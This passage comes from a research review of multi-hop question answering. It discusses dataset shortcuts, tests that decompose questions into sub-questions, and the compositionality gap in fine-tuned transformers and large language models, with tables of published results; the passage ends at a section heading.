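To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 chain questions by hand. Only 27 required both steps. In 35, the distracting paragraphs were too weak. One of these questions asks which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The ten paragraphs mention only one actress with a government position, so a reader can ignore the film. Another 26 questions contained more information than necessary. One asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and adds that he was known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company has only one founder. Eight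 needed only one fact, and the remaining four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

Skipping a step is not always a fault, as the redundant questions show. A careful person would also name the founder of Kaiser Ventures without checking what else he was known for. Tang and colleagues had annotators remove questions that did not need two facts, which should have eliminated many redundant ones. But the annotators saw only the two relevant paragraphs, so they could not tell whether the other eight contained other plausible answers. The *Kiss and Tell* question apparently passed this check, because Meng and colleagues use it to illustrate a test built from the same 1,000 questions.

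Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scores each sentence against the question without using any other sentence, then picks the one with the highest score. On HotpotQA, the chosen sentence contained the answer 57.2% of the time, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. For example, one question is in what city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office, and the sentence with the answer, "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", repeats most of the question. Such a model could answer somewhat fewer than 57.2% of the questions, because a sentence can contain several possible answers.

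Both experiments used specially built models, so they show what a system could do without joining facts. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, designed a test for any existing system. "DiRe" stands for disconnected reasoning, which means using the facts separately and never letting one affect how the system selects or uses the other. Suppose a question has passages *C* and needs the facts *f*₁ and *f*₂. The test has three steps:

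1. Remove *f*₁ from *C* and record the system's answer *a*₁ and its confidence *s*(*a*₁).
2. Put *f*₁ back, remove *f*₂, and record *a*₂ and *s*(*a*₂).
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence and compare it with the reference.

The system never receives both facts together, so a correct answer cannot come from connecting them in the text. In the Guns N' Roses example, a word-matching system would return 1999 with high confidence when the fact about Schwarzenegger's role is missing, and the test would select that answer. With more than two facts, the test tries every way of dividing them into two groups and counts the best result.

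To find how much of a system's ordinary score is possible this way, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of its ordinary score and its test score on each question. XLNet, a strong transformer at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA and lost only 17.5 of those points when the facts were separated. A much simpler network lost about as many, so most of XLNet's advantage came from answering without connecting facts. XLNet could earn the other 54.4 points from disconnected facts, though it may have connected the facts on some of those questions when both were available.

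### Adding text

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, checked 50 chain questions by hand and found that 26 allowed a reader to skip the first step. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The father is Peter Schmeichel, and the answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper". Only one passage mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a system can find the answer without knowing who the father is. Jiang and Bansal kept all the original facts and added passages that make such shortcuts ambiguous.

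To remove the shortcut, a program copies the passage that contains the answer and changes a word in the answer, for example turning "Goalkeeper" into "Defender". It also replaces the bridge entity with an unrelated title. Both passages now match the words about the vote, but only the original is about Kasper's father, so a system that first identifies him should still choose correctly. Adding such passages lowered the exact match score of a strong HotpotQA baseline from 42.3% to 26.7%. *Ask to Understand* (2022) reports a significant decline for DFGN on the same kind of material, so at least one of the systems in the sub-question test probably relied on shortcuts.

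Another possible cause of the drop is that near-copies of the right passage make a question harder for any reader, including one that follows the chain but sometimes loses track of it. Recovery after retraining does not prove that a model has learned to join facts, either. Jiang and Bansal's baseline recovered to 37.7% after they trained it on examples with added passages, but Min and colleagues saw a similar recovery in their single-paragraph BERT, which cannot join paragraphs. It fell from 67 to 47 F1 when they replaced the distracting paragraphs with ones chosen to fool it, and retraining brought it back to 60, so it must have found other cues.

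Later question sets have fewer shortcuts, but some remain. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, reports 55.9 F1 for a single-hop BERT model, 8.7 points lower than on HotpotQA. Newer systems have this problem too. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), pretrained language models guess based on surface plausibility when the context contains distractors. Closed-book models have no passage to match words in, but they can learn shortcuts from their training text.

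Shortcuts are thus a well-supported explanation for many correct answers to HotpotQA questions. The evidence linking them to failed sub-questions is less direct, because none of these experiments included sub-questions. Researchers would have to show that a system misses sub-questions mainly where a shortcut is available and rarely misses them elsewhere.

### Wrong answers and rejected wording

Premise 2 is that the system cannot answer a step, but the evidence is usually a single answer that failed exact match. For the three systems of Tang and colleagues, a looser score removed 11 or 12 points of the mismatch. The same problem affects a better-known result about language models.

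Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues (2024) designed *MoreHopQA* so that models could not simply copy answers from a passage. They selected two-hop questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and wrote 97 templates that each add an operation to the answer. For example, a question about when Louis XIV's father was born becomes one about the date a week after his birth. Other templates require the number of letters in a name or its last letter. A program calculates the new answers. After human checking, the set contained 1,118 questions.

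For each question, the models also answered five related ones: the original two-hop question, its two sub-questions, the added operation by itself, and the added operation combined with the second hop. The study calls it "perfect reasoning" when a model gets all six right. GPT-4 did so on 38.7% and Llama-3-70B on 33.4%. These are shares of all the questions tested, although the abstract presents them as shares of the correctly answered questions. GPT-4 was tested on only 150 questions, 58 of which met the standard, because running it on the full set would have cost too much.

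The table compares the published shares with new calculations that divide by the number of correct answers. All scores use exact match, and both models' prompts included two worked examples with written reasoning before each question.

| Percentage of questions | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Extended question right | 73.3 | 59.2 |
| All six right, out of all questions | 38.7 | 33.4 |
| All six right, out of correct extended answers | 52.7 | 56.4 |
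| Two-hop question right | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Two-hop question right but a sub-question wrong, out of all questions | 28.7 | 19.3 |
| Two-hop question right but a sub-question wrong, out of correct two-hop answers | 32.3 | 21.9 |

When GPT-4 answered an extended question correctly, it also got the other five right slightly more than half the time. Llama-3-70B did a little better, although it got all six right on a smaller share of all questions. On the original two-hop questions, the rate of answering the whole correctly but a part incorrectly was 32% for GPT-4 and 22% for Llama-3-70B, well below the 50–60% of the systems from 2019.

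Schnitzler and colleagues call these two-hop mismatches "shortcut reasoning" and conclude that GPT-4 relies on it heavily. Part of the effect seems to come from how the answers are worded. GPT-4 got 88.7% exact match on the two-hop questions but only 72.7% on the first sub-questions, where its F1 was 84.0%. The first sub-question answers that failed exact match must therefore have had an average F1 of about 40%, so many of them shared words with the reference. GPT-4 missed only 15 of the second sub-questions, so at least 28 of its 43 mismatches involve a wrong first sub-question.

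For example, one question is about the paternal grandmother of Mervyn Tuchet, 4th Earl of Castlehaven, and its first sub-question is who his father was. The reference answer to the sub-question is "Mervyn Tuchet, 2nd Earl of Castlehaven". A model that answers "Mervyn Tuchet" has identified the right man, but it gets no credit under plain exact match and an F1 of only 0.5. If it then names the grandmother, Lucy Mervyn, in exactly the right form, it appears to have answered the whole question correctly without the first step.

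The models in this experiment wrote out their reasoning, so one could also look there for the missing step. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) classifies written reasoning this way, with a separate category for correct answers reached in fewer hops than the question requires. Checking the written reasoning avoids the wording problem, but it assumes that the model used the steps it wrote.

### Familiar facts in an unfamiliar form

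Under Premise 1, a system that can use a fact can also report it. This is doubtful for systems like DFGN, which were trained on HotpotQA questions meant to need two facts. A short question about one fact looks unlike anything they were trained to answer. Such a system may have learned to find the film as part of a longer search without learning to stop there and return it.

Ho and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained four versions of a transformer on 2WikiMultihopQA. One learned only to answer the questions. The others also learned to mark the supporting sentences, to write the facts as triples such as (Charles of Valois, father, Philip III of France), or both. If practice with the intermediate facts makes a system better at working through the steps, it should also help the system answer sub-questions.

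Compared with training only on answers, training on all three tasks raised exact match on the ordinary questions from 72.0% to 73.6% but lowered the score on an altered set from 37.1% to 34.2%. To make the altered set, the researchers replaced chain questions with one of their sub-questions and reversed the comparison questions, for example by changing "born first" to "born later". Nearly half of the original set consists of comparisons, so we can't tell from these totals how much of the drop comes from sub-questions alone.

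On the altered set, the version trained on all three tasks wrote the triples correctly in 6,450 cases, but answered the question correctly in only 2,420 of those, or 37.5%. When asked who directed the film *Polish-Russian War*, it produced the correct triple, with Xawery Żuławski as director, but in the same run answered "Andrzej Żuławski", the director's father. When asked for Francesca von Habsburg's spouse, it correctly extracted Karl von Habsburg as her husband, but answered with the name of Karl's mother.

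In both examples the system had the fact but failed the question about it, which premise 1 rules out. Each wrong answer is also one step beyond the right one. A system trained on questions such as "Who is the father of the director?" might well continue to the father when asked only for the director. Two published examples cannot show how common this error is, but it could explain some cases where a system answers the composed question correctly and gets an easier part wrong.

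If unfamiliar form were the main cause of mismatches, a system that also practised single-hop questions should have far fewer of them. Deng and colleagues attribute the failures on sub-questions to forgetting, in which training on multi-hop questions overwrites what a network has learned about simple ones. To prevent this, they built PCL by training a network on single-hop questions, freezing it, and adding new sub-networks for the multi-hop task. PCL kept good performance on the sub-questions, but its whole-right, part-wrong rate was still about 41%, only a point below that of the older HGN. The two systems differ in other ways, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that forgetting accounts for only a modest part of the mismatch.

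General-purpose language models have seen plenty of simple questions, so unfamiliar form should matter less for them. A sub-question can still be unclear out of context, for instance when several films would fit a description. The prompts in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reduce this problem by including the composed question and stating which steps came before the sub-question. But the composed question may give the model extra clues to the intermediate answer, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model can answer the step alone.

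### Using a passage without answering a question about it

Meng and colleagues tested premise 1 on a current type of model by checking whether a passage affects the answer even when the model fails the sub-question about it. They started with the 1,000 questions of Tang and colleagues and supplied only the two relevant passages for each. To exclude shortcuts and remembered answers, they removed every question that the tested models could answer with one passage or none, which left 182. GPT-4o-mini translated these questions and their passages into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, so that the question and each passage could be in different languages.

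The main model was Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model from Google. Its average F1 was 45.7 when everything was in one language, 44.7 when the first passage was in another language, and 39.3 when the second was. At first, these results looked like evidence that the model neglected the first passage, which identifies the bridge entity.

When the question and both passages were in English, Gemma missed only the first sub-question in 7% of the multi-hop questions it answered correctly, and at least one sub-question in 12%. When the languages were mixed, the share with only the first sub-question wrong rose to between 12% and 33%, depending on the language of the question, and was highest for Chinese. These percentages are based on few questions. An average F1 of 55 on the English set implies roughly a hundred correct answers, so 7% is about seven. Scoring may also explain some of the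 increase, since a name copied from an English passage will not match a reference answer written in Chinese or Arabic characters.

Tang and colleagues inferred that Gemma did not work through the first step in these cases. The researchers checked this by removing one token of the passages at a time and measuring how much the probability of the correct final answer changed. They added up the changes for each passage to get its contribution, expressed as a share of the total for both. If Gemma had ignored the first passage, that passage's share would be close to zero. When the model missed the first sub-question, the share was at least one third, and it was usually higher than when the model answered both sub-questions correctly.

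The scores show that the first passage mattered, but not that Gemma extracted the bridge entity from it. The passage may have helped by establishing the topic, or by containing a name that also occurs in the second passage. Because the two shares always add up to 100%, a third of the total can be a small effect if the total is small.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted increasing numbers of passages between the two relevant ones. Some were on topics similar to the first passage, and others were unrelated. They used only the mixed-language cases in which Gemma had answered the composed question correctly but missed the first sub-question. Some decline was expected, since scores on cases chosen for their correct answers can hardly improve, but F1 fell more when the inserted passages were related. This suggests that Gemma was using the first passage, because similar text should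 do no extra harm to a model that ignores it. Putting the second passage before the first also lowered the scores.

Jiang and Bansal interpreted a drop in performance after adding passages as a sign of shortcuts, whereas Meng and colleagues interpreted one as a sign that the model used the first step. The two interpretations are compatible because the added passages imitate different parts of the chain. Jiang and Bansal copied the passage containing the answer and removed its connection to the bridge entity, so a system that had identified the entity could reject the copy. Meng and colleagues added passages that compete with the one identifying the entity, which should mainly disturb a system that relies on that passage.

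The filtering also supports critics of premise 1. The models failed every remaining question when they did not have the first passage. When Gemma answers such a question correctly with both passages but cannot answer the sub-question about the first, the most natural explanation is that it took something from that passage which it could not report separately. The filter is imperfect, though. In the *Kiss and Tell* question, the passage about Shirley Temple mentions that she was an ambassador as well as Chief of Protocol, the expected answer. A model that sees only this passage might choose "ambassador" and fail, and the question would remain in the set even though the film does not help to decide between the two positions.

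These results weaken the inference that a model that fails to answer part of a question did not use that part. Gemma's failures on the first sub-question are compatible with the model using the first passage to narrow down the answer without ever settling on a named bridge entity. This would differ from the step-by-step reasoning that the decomposition describes, but it would still use the first fact.

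Research on arithmetic offers a loose parallel, in which investigators could examine the model's internal process. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, they found features that work like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school. This explanation did not come from observing its own process. A sub-question is about a fact rather than a method, but answering it also starts a new computation, which need not repeat what happened inside the model when it answered the whole question.

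## When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

A model that answers a composed question correctly but misses a sub-question may have used a fact that it could not report. That can't explain the opposite mismatch, in which the model reports both facts correctly but gets the composed question wrong. Either it failed to combine the facts when asked the composed question, or the test asked or scored the three questions in a way that makes a sound model look inconsistent.

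### Two fine-tuned transformers

Jiang and colleagues looked for such cases in two systems. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on various question-answering datasets, answered closed-book. RAG's generator received two passages for each sub-question, one that contained the answer and one that did not, and all of these passages together for the composed question. The researchers fine-tuned both systems on single-hop and multi-hop questions from ComplexWebQuestions, so both kinds of question were familiar. They scored answers by exact match. If a question had several answers, the system had to list all of them and nothing else.

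| Percentage of questions | UnifiedQA | RAG |
|---|---|---|
| First sub-question right | 32.9 | 58.7 |
| Second sub-question right | 49.1 | 65.1 |
| Composed question right | 33.3 | 60.3 |
| Composed question right, if both parts are right | 85 | 88 |
| Composed question right, if only the second part is right | 46 | 75 |

Even when they answered both parts correctly, UnifiedQA got the composed question wrong in 15% of cases and RAG in 12%. These compositionality gaps are in the same range as those of the three systems from 2019.

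In one example, the system had to name the 2011 president of the country where Cerveceria Modelo makes Corona light beer. When asked only for the country, it answered Mexico, and when asked who was Mexico's president in 2011, it answered Felipe Calderón. But when given the composed question, it answered Juan Manuel Santos, who was then president of Colombia. Jiang and colleagues note that the wrong answers are usually of the right type, as here, where the system named another Latin American president from the right year.

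Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) write in *ImplicitHop* that models which answer two questions correctly "often" fail the question that composes them. "Often" is too strong for UnifiedQA and RAG, which failed about one in seven or eight of the questions whose parts they could answer. Given how often each system got the harder part right, these failures make up at most about 5% of all questions for UnifiedQA and 7% for RAG. The failures show that being able to answer the sub-questions does not guarantee a correct answer to the whole, but a system that usually followed the decomposition and occasionally made a mistake would produce similar numbers.

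The bottom row of the table is a reason to think that the gap understates the difficulty. RAG answered 75% of the composed questions correctly even when it got the first part wrong. If it could get by without the first fact just as often when it knew that fact, many of its successes with both parts right did not depend on joining anything. Let *r*₁₁ be the success rate with both parts right and *r*₀₁ the rate with only the second part right. On the questions where the system had to join the facts, its success rate would then be

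(*r*₁₁ − *r*₀₁) / (1 − *r*₀₁),

which is (0.88 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 52% for RAG and (0.85 − 0.46) / 0.54 = 72% for UnifiedQA. The corresponding failure rates are 48% and 28%, far above 12% and 15%.

This estimate is rough and probably too high. Some first sub-questions in ComplexWebQuestions ask for a list, and a system can miss an item that it doesn't need for the composed question. For example, one system was asked for the leader of France in 2012 and named only Nicolas Sarkozy, while the reference answer also included François Hollande. The system then correctly answered the composed question with Sarkozy. Such a case counts as success without the first part, although the system knew everything it needed. The failure rate on questions that really require joining the parts therefore probably lies between the measured gap and the estimate.

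### Agreement at each step

Jiang and colleagues also compared the systems' answers with each other. For the final answer, they used the agreement rate, which compares the direct answer with the chain answer. For the first step, they added the words "Intermediate answer:" to the composed question and compared the reply with the answer to the first sub-question.

UnifiedQA's answers matched on 50.8% of questions at the first step and 36.1% at the second. RAG's matched on 79.6% and 65.5%. Agreement falls at the second step partly because a different first answer changes the next question. On chain questions alone, the final answers matched slightly more often, at 43.2% for UnifiedQA and 67.5% for RAG.

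UnifiedQA's low agreement rates are easy to miss if you look only at accuracy. It got 31.4% of the final answers right when it answered directly and 32.2% when it went through the chain, but the two routes led to different answers on almost two thirds of the questions. Much of this disagreement probably comes from guessing. A closed-book system that lacks a fact still has to produce some name, and it may produce a different one when the wording changes. So a low agreement rate is weaker evidence of trouble joining facts than the compositionality gap is, because it includes all the questions on which the system lacked a fact.

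On chain questions, both systems named the bridge entity about as well when prompted from the composed question as when given the sub-question for the first step. RAG was right 76.8% of the time from the composed question and 73.9% from the sub-question, while UnifiedQA scored 48.5% and 51.9%. This does not prove that they used the bridge entity when they gave only the final answer.

The researchers repeated the accuracy test on the 1,000 HotpotQA questions from Tang and colleagues, without training the models further. UnifiedQA answered 1.2% of the composed questions correctly and RAG about 6%, too few to usefully compare accuracy on the parts and the whole.

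### The gap in language models

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2022 in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, the study tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the models consistently failed on questions whose hops they could solve separately.

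Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models, using 18 kinds of task. One task goes from a landmark to its country to that country's capital, and another goes from a word to its antonym to the antonym's Spanish translation. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and then a new input. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. The share of examples on which the model could do every step was uncorrelated, across tasks, with the share on which it could also do the whole.

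They compared a wider set of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples each: translating a word's antonym into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country where a park is located, and giving the birth year of a book's author.

| Model | Compositionality gap (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39 |
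| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 49 |
| o4-mini (reasons before answering) | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons before answering) | 31 |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter version. It is fair to say that these models often answer the parts correctly and the whole incorrectly. They also had a harder task than UnifiedQA and RAG, which had been trained on thousands of composed questions of the same kinds as those in the test.

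The wrong answers can be of a different type from the Colombian president. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains such as *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. The models got nearly all the individual facts right but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 composed questions correctly in their first wording. Typically they stopped after the first step and returned the bridge entity, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

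Rewording the composed questions changed which ones the models got right. Gemma-3-1B got all 40 single facts right and answered 11 of the 20 composed questions correctly in each of two wordings, but it answered only nine correctly in both. For the other four questions it got right at least once, the wording determined whether the result counted as a failure to join facts. A gap between single-fact and composed accuracy measured with one wording per question therefore partly reflects the choice of wording. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also describes failures on two-hop questions as unstable across domains and settings.

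To handle the same instability in answers about the parts, Yu and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model answered several rewordings consistently. Their two-fact questions ask which of two events came first, such as the telephone or flight. Among the cases that passed this stricter check, Qwen3-8B failed on none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 on 9 of 19. The first two results are too close to tell apart with so few cases. DeepHermes-3 did about as badly as guessing at random between the two events, though it knew the facts about as reliably as the other two models. With six facts to combine, every model in the study failed at least two thirds of the time.

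### Shortcuts learned from training text

Researchers disagreed for some time about whether language models can combine remembered facts without writing out the intermediate steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes the earlier evidence as mixed and inconclusive. One difficulty is that a model that knows both facts may still reach the correct answer through a shortcut. That answer counts as a success when the compositionality gap is calculated, so the gap comes out too small.

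Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, explain how this can happen in a closed-book test. Their example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model can reach that answer without identifying 1984, because many texts mention Johansson and the United States together. It may also answer "United States" because that is a common way to complete a sentence ending in "the country of". The first shortcut links the answer to the head entity, the person or thing the question starts from, and the second links it to the question's wording.

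To measure latent composition without these shortcuts, Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took pairs of connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and dropped those with an obvious link between head entity and answer. For instance, they dropped a question about an Olympic host if that country was also the person's birthplace. They also removed head entities that give the bridge away, such as the University of Washington for the United States.
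2. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and removed every question whose head entity and answer occur in the same document, under any of their names.
3. They asked each model the question again without the head entity, for example with "the person" in place of Scarlett Johansson's name. If the model still gave the right answer, they did not count its correct answer to the full question.
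4. They discarded correct answers in which the model had first written the bridge entity or had listed several candidates.

The first two steps left 7,232 questions. For each model, the researchers took the questions whose two facts it knew and calculated how often it answered the composed question correctly. They call this rate latent composability. It equals 100% minus the compositionality gap on the questions that remain.

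| Latent composability (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity is a country | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Bridge entity is a year | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| All questions | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The two best models usually succeeded when the bridge was a country, as in a question asking for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located. They nearly always failed when it was a year, as in a question asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. The overall score of about 8% mostly reflects the year questions, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, or 96%. Only 166 have a country as the bridge, because country questions were much more likely to have a head entity and an answer that occur together somewhere, and the filter removed most of them. If the mix had been the opposite, the same models would have looked very good at latent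 composition.

The two groups differ in more than the type of bridge entity. Country questions mostly ask for an anthem or a standard country code, while year questions mostly ask for prize winners and Olympic cities. Each model could give the second fact in both groups, but its recall may have been more reliable for anthems than for laureates. The comparison therefore shows that some pairs of facts are far easier to combine than others, but not how much of this is due to the bridge.

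The filters can also be too strict, because steps 3 and 4 can only remove correct answers. If a model could have guessed the United States but in fact worked through 1984, its correct answer isn't counted, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table. Yang and colleagues built a second dataset, with almost the same mix of question types and none of the filters, to see how much the precautions matter. Averaged over models, latent composability was about three times as high on that dataset.

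They also checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues used to introduce the gap. For 85% of those questions, the celebrity and the answer appear together in at least one document in a single public training collection. The figure was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country and 21% for questions about the country's name in Urdu. These overlaps make a shortcut possible but don't prove that a model used one. Still, they suggest that the early measurements of the gap were more likely too low than too high.

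The strongest evidence that latent composition occurs comes from OLMo 7B, a model whose training text is public, as is the order in which it was used. Yang and colleagues examined 557 versions of the model saved at different points in training. In 110 cases, the model answered both single-fact questions correctly at some point and did not seem to be guessing, and the head entity and the answer had never appeared together in its training text. It answered the composed question correctly at some point in 13 of these cases. In 12 of the 13, it began to do so only after it had learned both single facts, as one would expect if it was joining them.

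Invented facts are another way to rule out shortcuts, since no other text can connect them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a model trained on made-up biographies in which people have friends and enemies. The model answered 97% of the single-hop questions correctly and almost none of the two-hop questions.

### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

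RAG, which also had passages to read, had a slightly smaller gap than UnifiedQA. Detkov and colleagues tested directly how much having the facts in the prompt helps. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and asked open models about them with reasoning turned off. In one condition, the model had to rely on memory, and the researchers used only chains for which it had answered every fact correctly as a separate question. In another, the prompt listed the facts with invented names in place of the real ones, mixed with 16 other chains of the same form, so the model could not answer from memory.

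With two facts in the prompt, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron all answered every question correctly. From memory they answered 37–64% correctly, which means a compositionality gap of 36–63%. On questions with four or more facts, none of them got more than 12% right from memory. The memory scores for two facts are far above the 8% in SOCRATES, at least in part because of the choice of questions. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain, but they didn't search training text for entities that occur together, so some correct answers may come from shortcuts.

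Putting the facts in the prompt does not solve the problem for longer chains. Kimi answered 99% of questions correctly with three facts, 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six. Each score is a smaller fraction of the one before (0.82, then 0.72, then 0.50), so each added step was harder than the last. When the facts used real names, so that the models could also draw on memory, the three models scored 36–71% with six facts.

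Results also depend on the form of the facts. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues described a random network of 50 to 60 points by listing which pairs are connected. The same three models named a neighbour of a given point correctly 99–100% of the time, but named a point exactly two steps away correctly only 9–40% of the time. This task is harder than following a chain of named relations because the model must also check that the two points are not directly connected. Yu and colleagues also found frequent failures when they supplied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with invented facts about families, places and numbers. The model answered all the sub-questions correctly in 36 of 165 cases, but failed on most of the composed questions in those cases. The published rates for the separate tasks add up to 28 failures out of 36, or 78%, although Yu and colleagues report a total of 88.9%.

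Gemma-3-27B, which Meng and colleagues tested with both relevant passages in the prompt, made fewer such errors. Their "compositional failure ratio", the share of wrong composed answers that were errors of this kind, was 14% when the question and both passages were in English and 18% when everything was in Chinese, the highest figure in the study. It fell to between 5% and 11% when the languages were mixed. Mixing languages also causes other mistakes, which lower the ratio by increasing the total number of wrong answers, so the drop doesn't mean that Gemma joined facts better across languages.

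The English figure gives an approximate compositionality gap. When Gemma answered the composed question correctly, it also got both parts right about 88% of the time. If it answered about half of the English questions correctly, the gap is 0.14 × 0.5 / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.5), or about 14%. That is close to the results for UnifiedQA and RAG, on questions from which Meng and colleagues had removed those answerable with one passage or none.

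### Writing out the steps

In SOCRATES, GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the questions whose facts it knew when it had to reply at once, and 92.8% when it could reason in writing first. Written reasoning worked about equally well for countries and for years. Larger models gained much more in written reasoning than in latent composition. When a model could answer a question at once, it could almost always answer it with written reasoning too. Yu and colleagues report a smaller effect, with written reasoning correcting 70–75% of the failures.

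These results fit Khandelwal and Pavlick's comparison, in which models that reason before answering had smaller gaps than models that don't. Even with room for 2,000 tokens of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 still failed on 31% of the examples whose steps it could do separately. It is unclear why a model that can write "Iraq" and then "Baghdad" fails so often. Some of these errors may come from exact-match scoring or from misreading what the ten examples in the prompt asked for.

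Meng and colleagues tried two remedies on the cases where Gemma answered both sub-questions correctly but got the composed question wrong. Telling the model to think step by step helped only partly, and supplying the sub-questions worked better. Gemma first answered the sub-question about the bridge entity, then the second sub-question with its first answer filled in, and finally the composed question, given both sub-questions and its answers to them. The average F1 rose from 7.16 to 39.77.

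The starting score is low because the researchers selected these cases for their wrong answers. It had little room to fall, so almost any change to the prompt would have raised it. The comparison with step-by-step prompting is more informative because both methods started from the same failures. Scores on the full set of questions also rose in every language, which selection cannot explain.

An F1 of 40 is also surprisingly low for this task. In a chain, the answer to the second sub-question is the answer to the composed question, so by the last stage it was already in the prompt and Gemma only had to repeat it. Replacing the model's own answers with the reference answers barely changed the result on these cases. The remaining errors can't be explained by a failure to join facts. Some could be answers in the wrong language or worded differently from the reference, and such answers may also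 have inflated the original count of failures. The method is a diagnostic tool, as Meng and colleagues emphasize, because someone has to supply a correct decomposition.

### Newer models that answer at once

The models in the SOCRATES experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and latent composition has improved since. In a set of questions from January 2026, the bridge entity is usually a number, and the model must name something that the number identifies. One question asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. The use of numbers makes these questions similar to the year questions that GPT-4o almost always failed. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. The models had to reply immediately, and any written reasoning counted as an error.

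| Percentage correct | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler tokens | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler tokens | 60 | 34 |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so its scores depend on a workaround that writes the start of the model's reply. There is a small chance that the model still sometimes used hidden reasoning.

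Filler tokens are text placed before the answer that contains no relevant facts or intermediate results. Here they are the numbers from 1 to 300. A transformer does some computation for every token, so filler lets it do more before answering. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that models released before 2024 could not make use of this. Claude Opus 4.5 can, and filler raised its score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. The gain on two-hop questions is larger, at 14 points for both Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Whether a score with filler still measures latent composition depends partly on how the term is defined, because the model writes down no intermediate answer but does receive more input than the question alone.

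The percentages in the table are shares of all questions, whether or not the model knew each fact, so subtracting them from 100 does not give the compositionality gap. For the strongest models, the result should be close to the gap. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it was allowed to reason. GPT-4's knowledge of the individual facts was not checked this way, so some of its failures may be due to facts it did not know.

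GPT-6 Astra, a later model from 2026, can handle longer chains. In a small informal test, it and the older GPT-5.6 Sol answered 24 handwritten questions, each at least 20 times, without reasoning tokens. The questions in one group all involve the same city, whose airport is named after an inventor. They ask which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and they differ only in how they identify the city.

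| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra (% correct) | GPT-5.6 Sol (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, on the longest river flowing through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, on the longest river flowing through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

Nobody asked Astra for each fact separately in this test, so these are not strictly cases where the parts are right and the whole is wrong. But the last two questions differ only in whether Astra had to supply the very well-known fact that Einstein was born in Ulm, and its score fell from 62% to 20% when it did. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain such a drop. The model could combine several facts at once, but it usually failed when it needed one more.

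## Explanations that place the fault in the test

Comparing a model's performance on the parts and the whole is informative only if the sub-questions ask for the same thing as the composed question and the model has an equal chance at each. Otherwise, even a model that joins facts well can produce mismatches. Several features of the published experiments could have caused such mismatches, and each would affect the results differently.

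### Sub-questions that ask for something else

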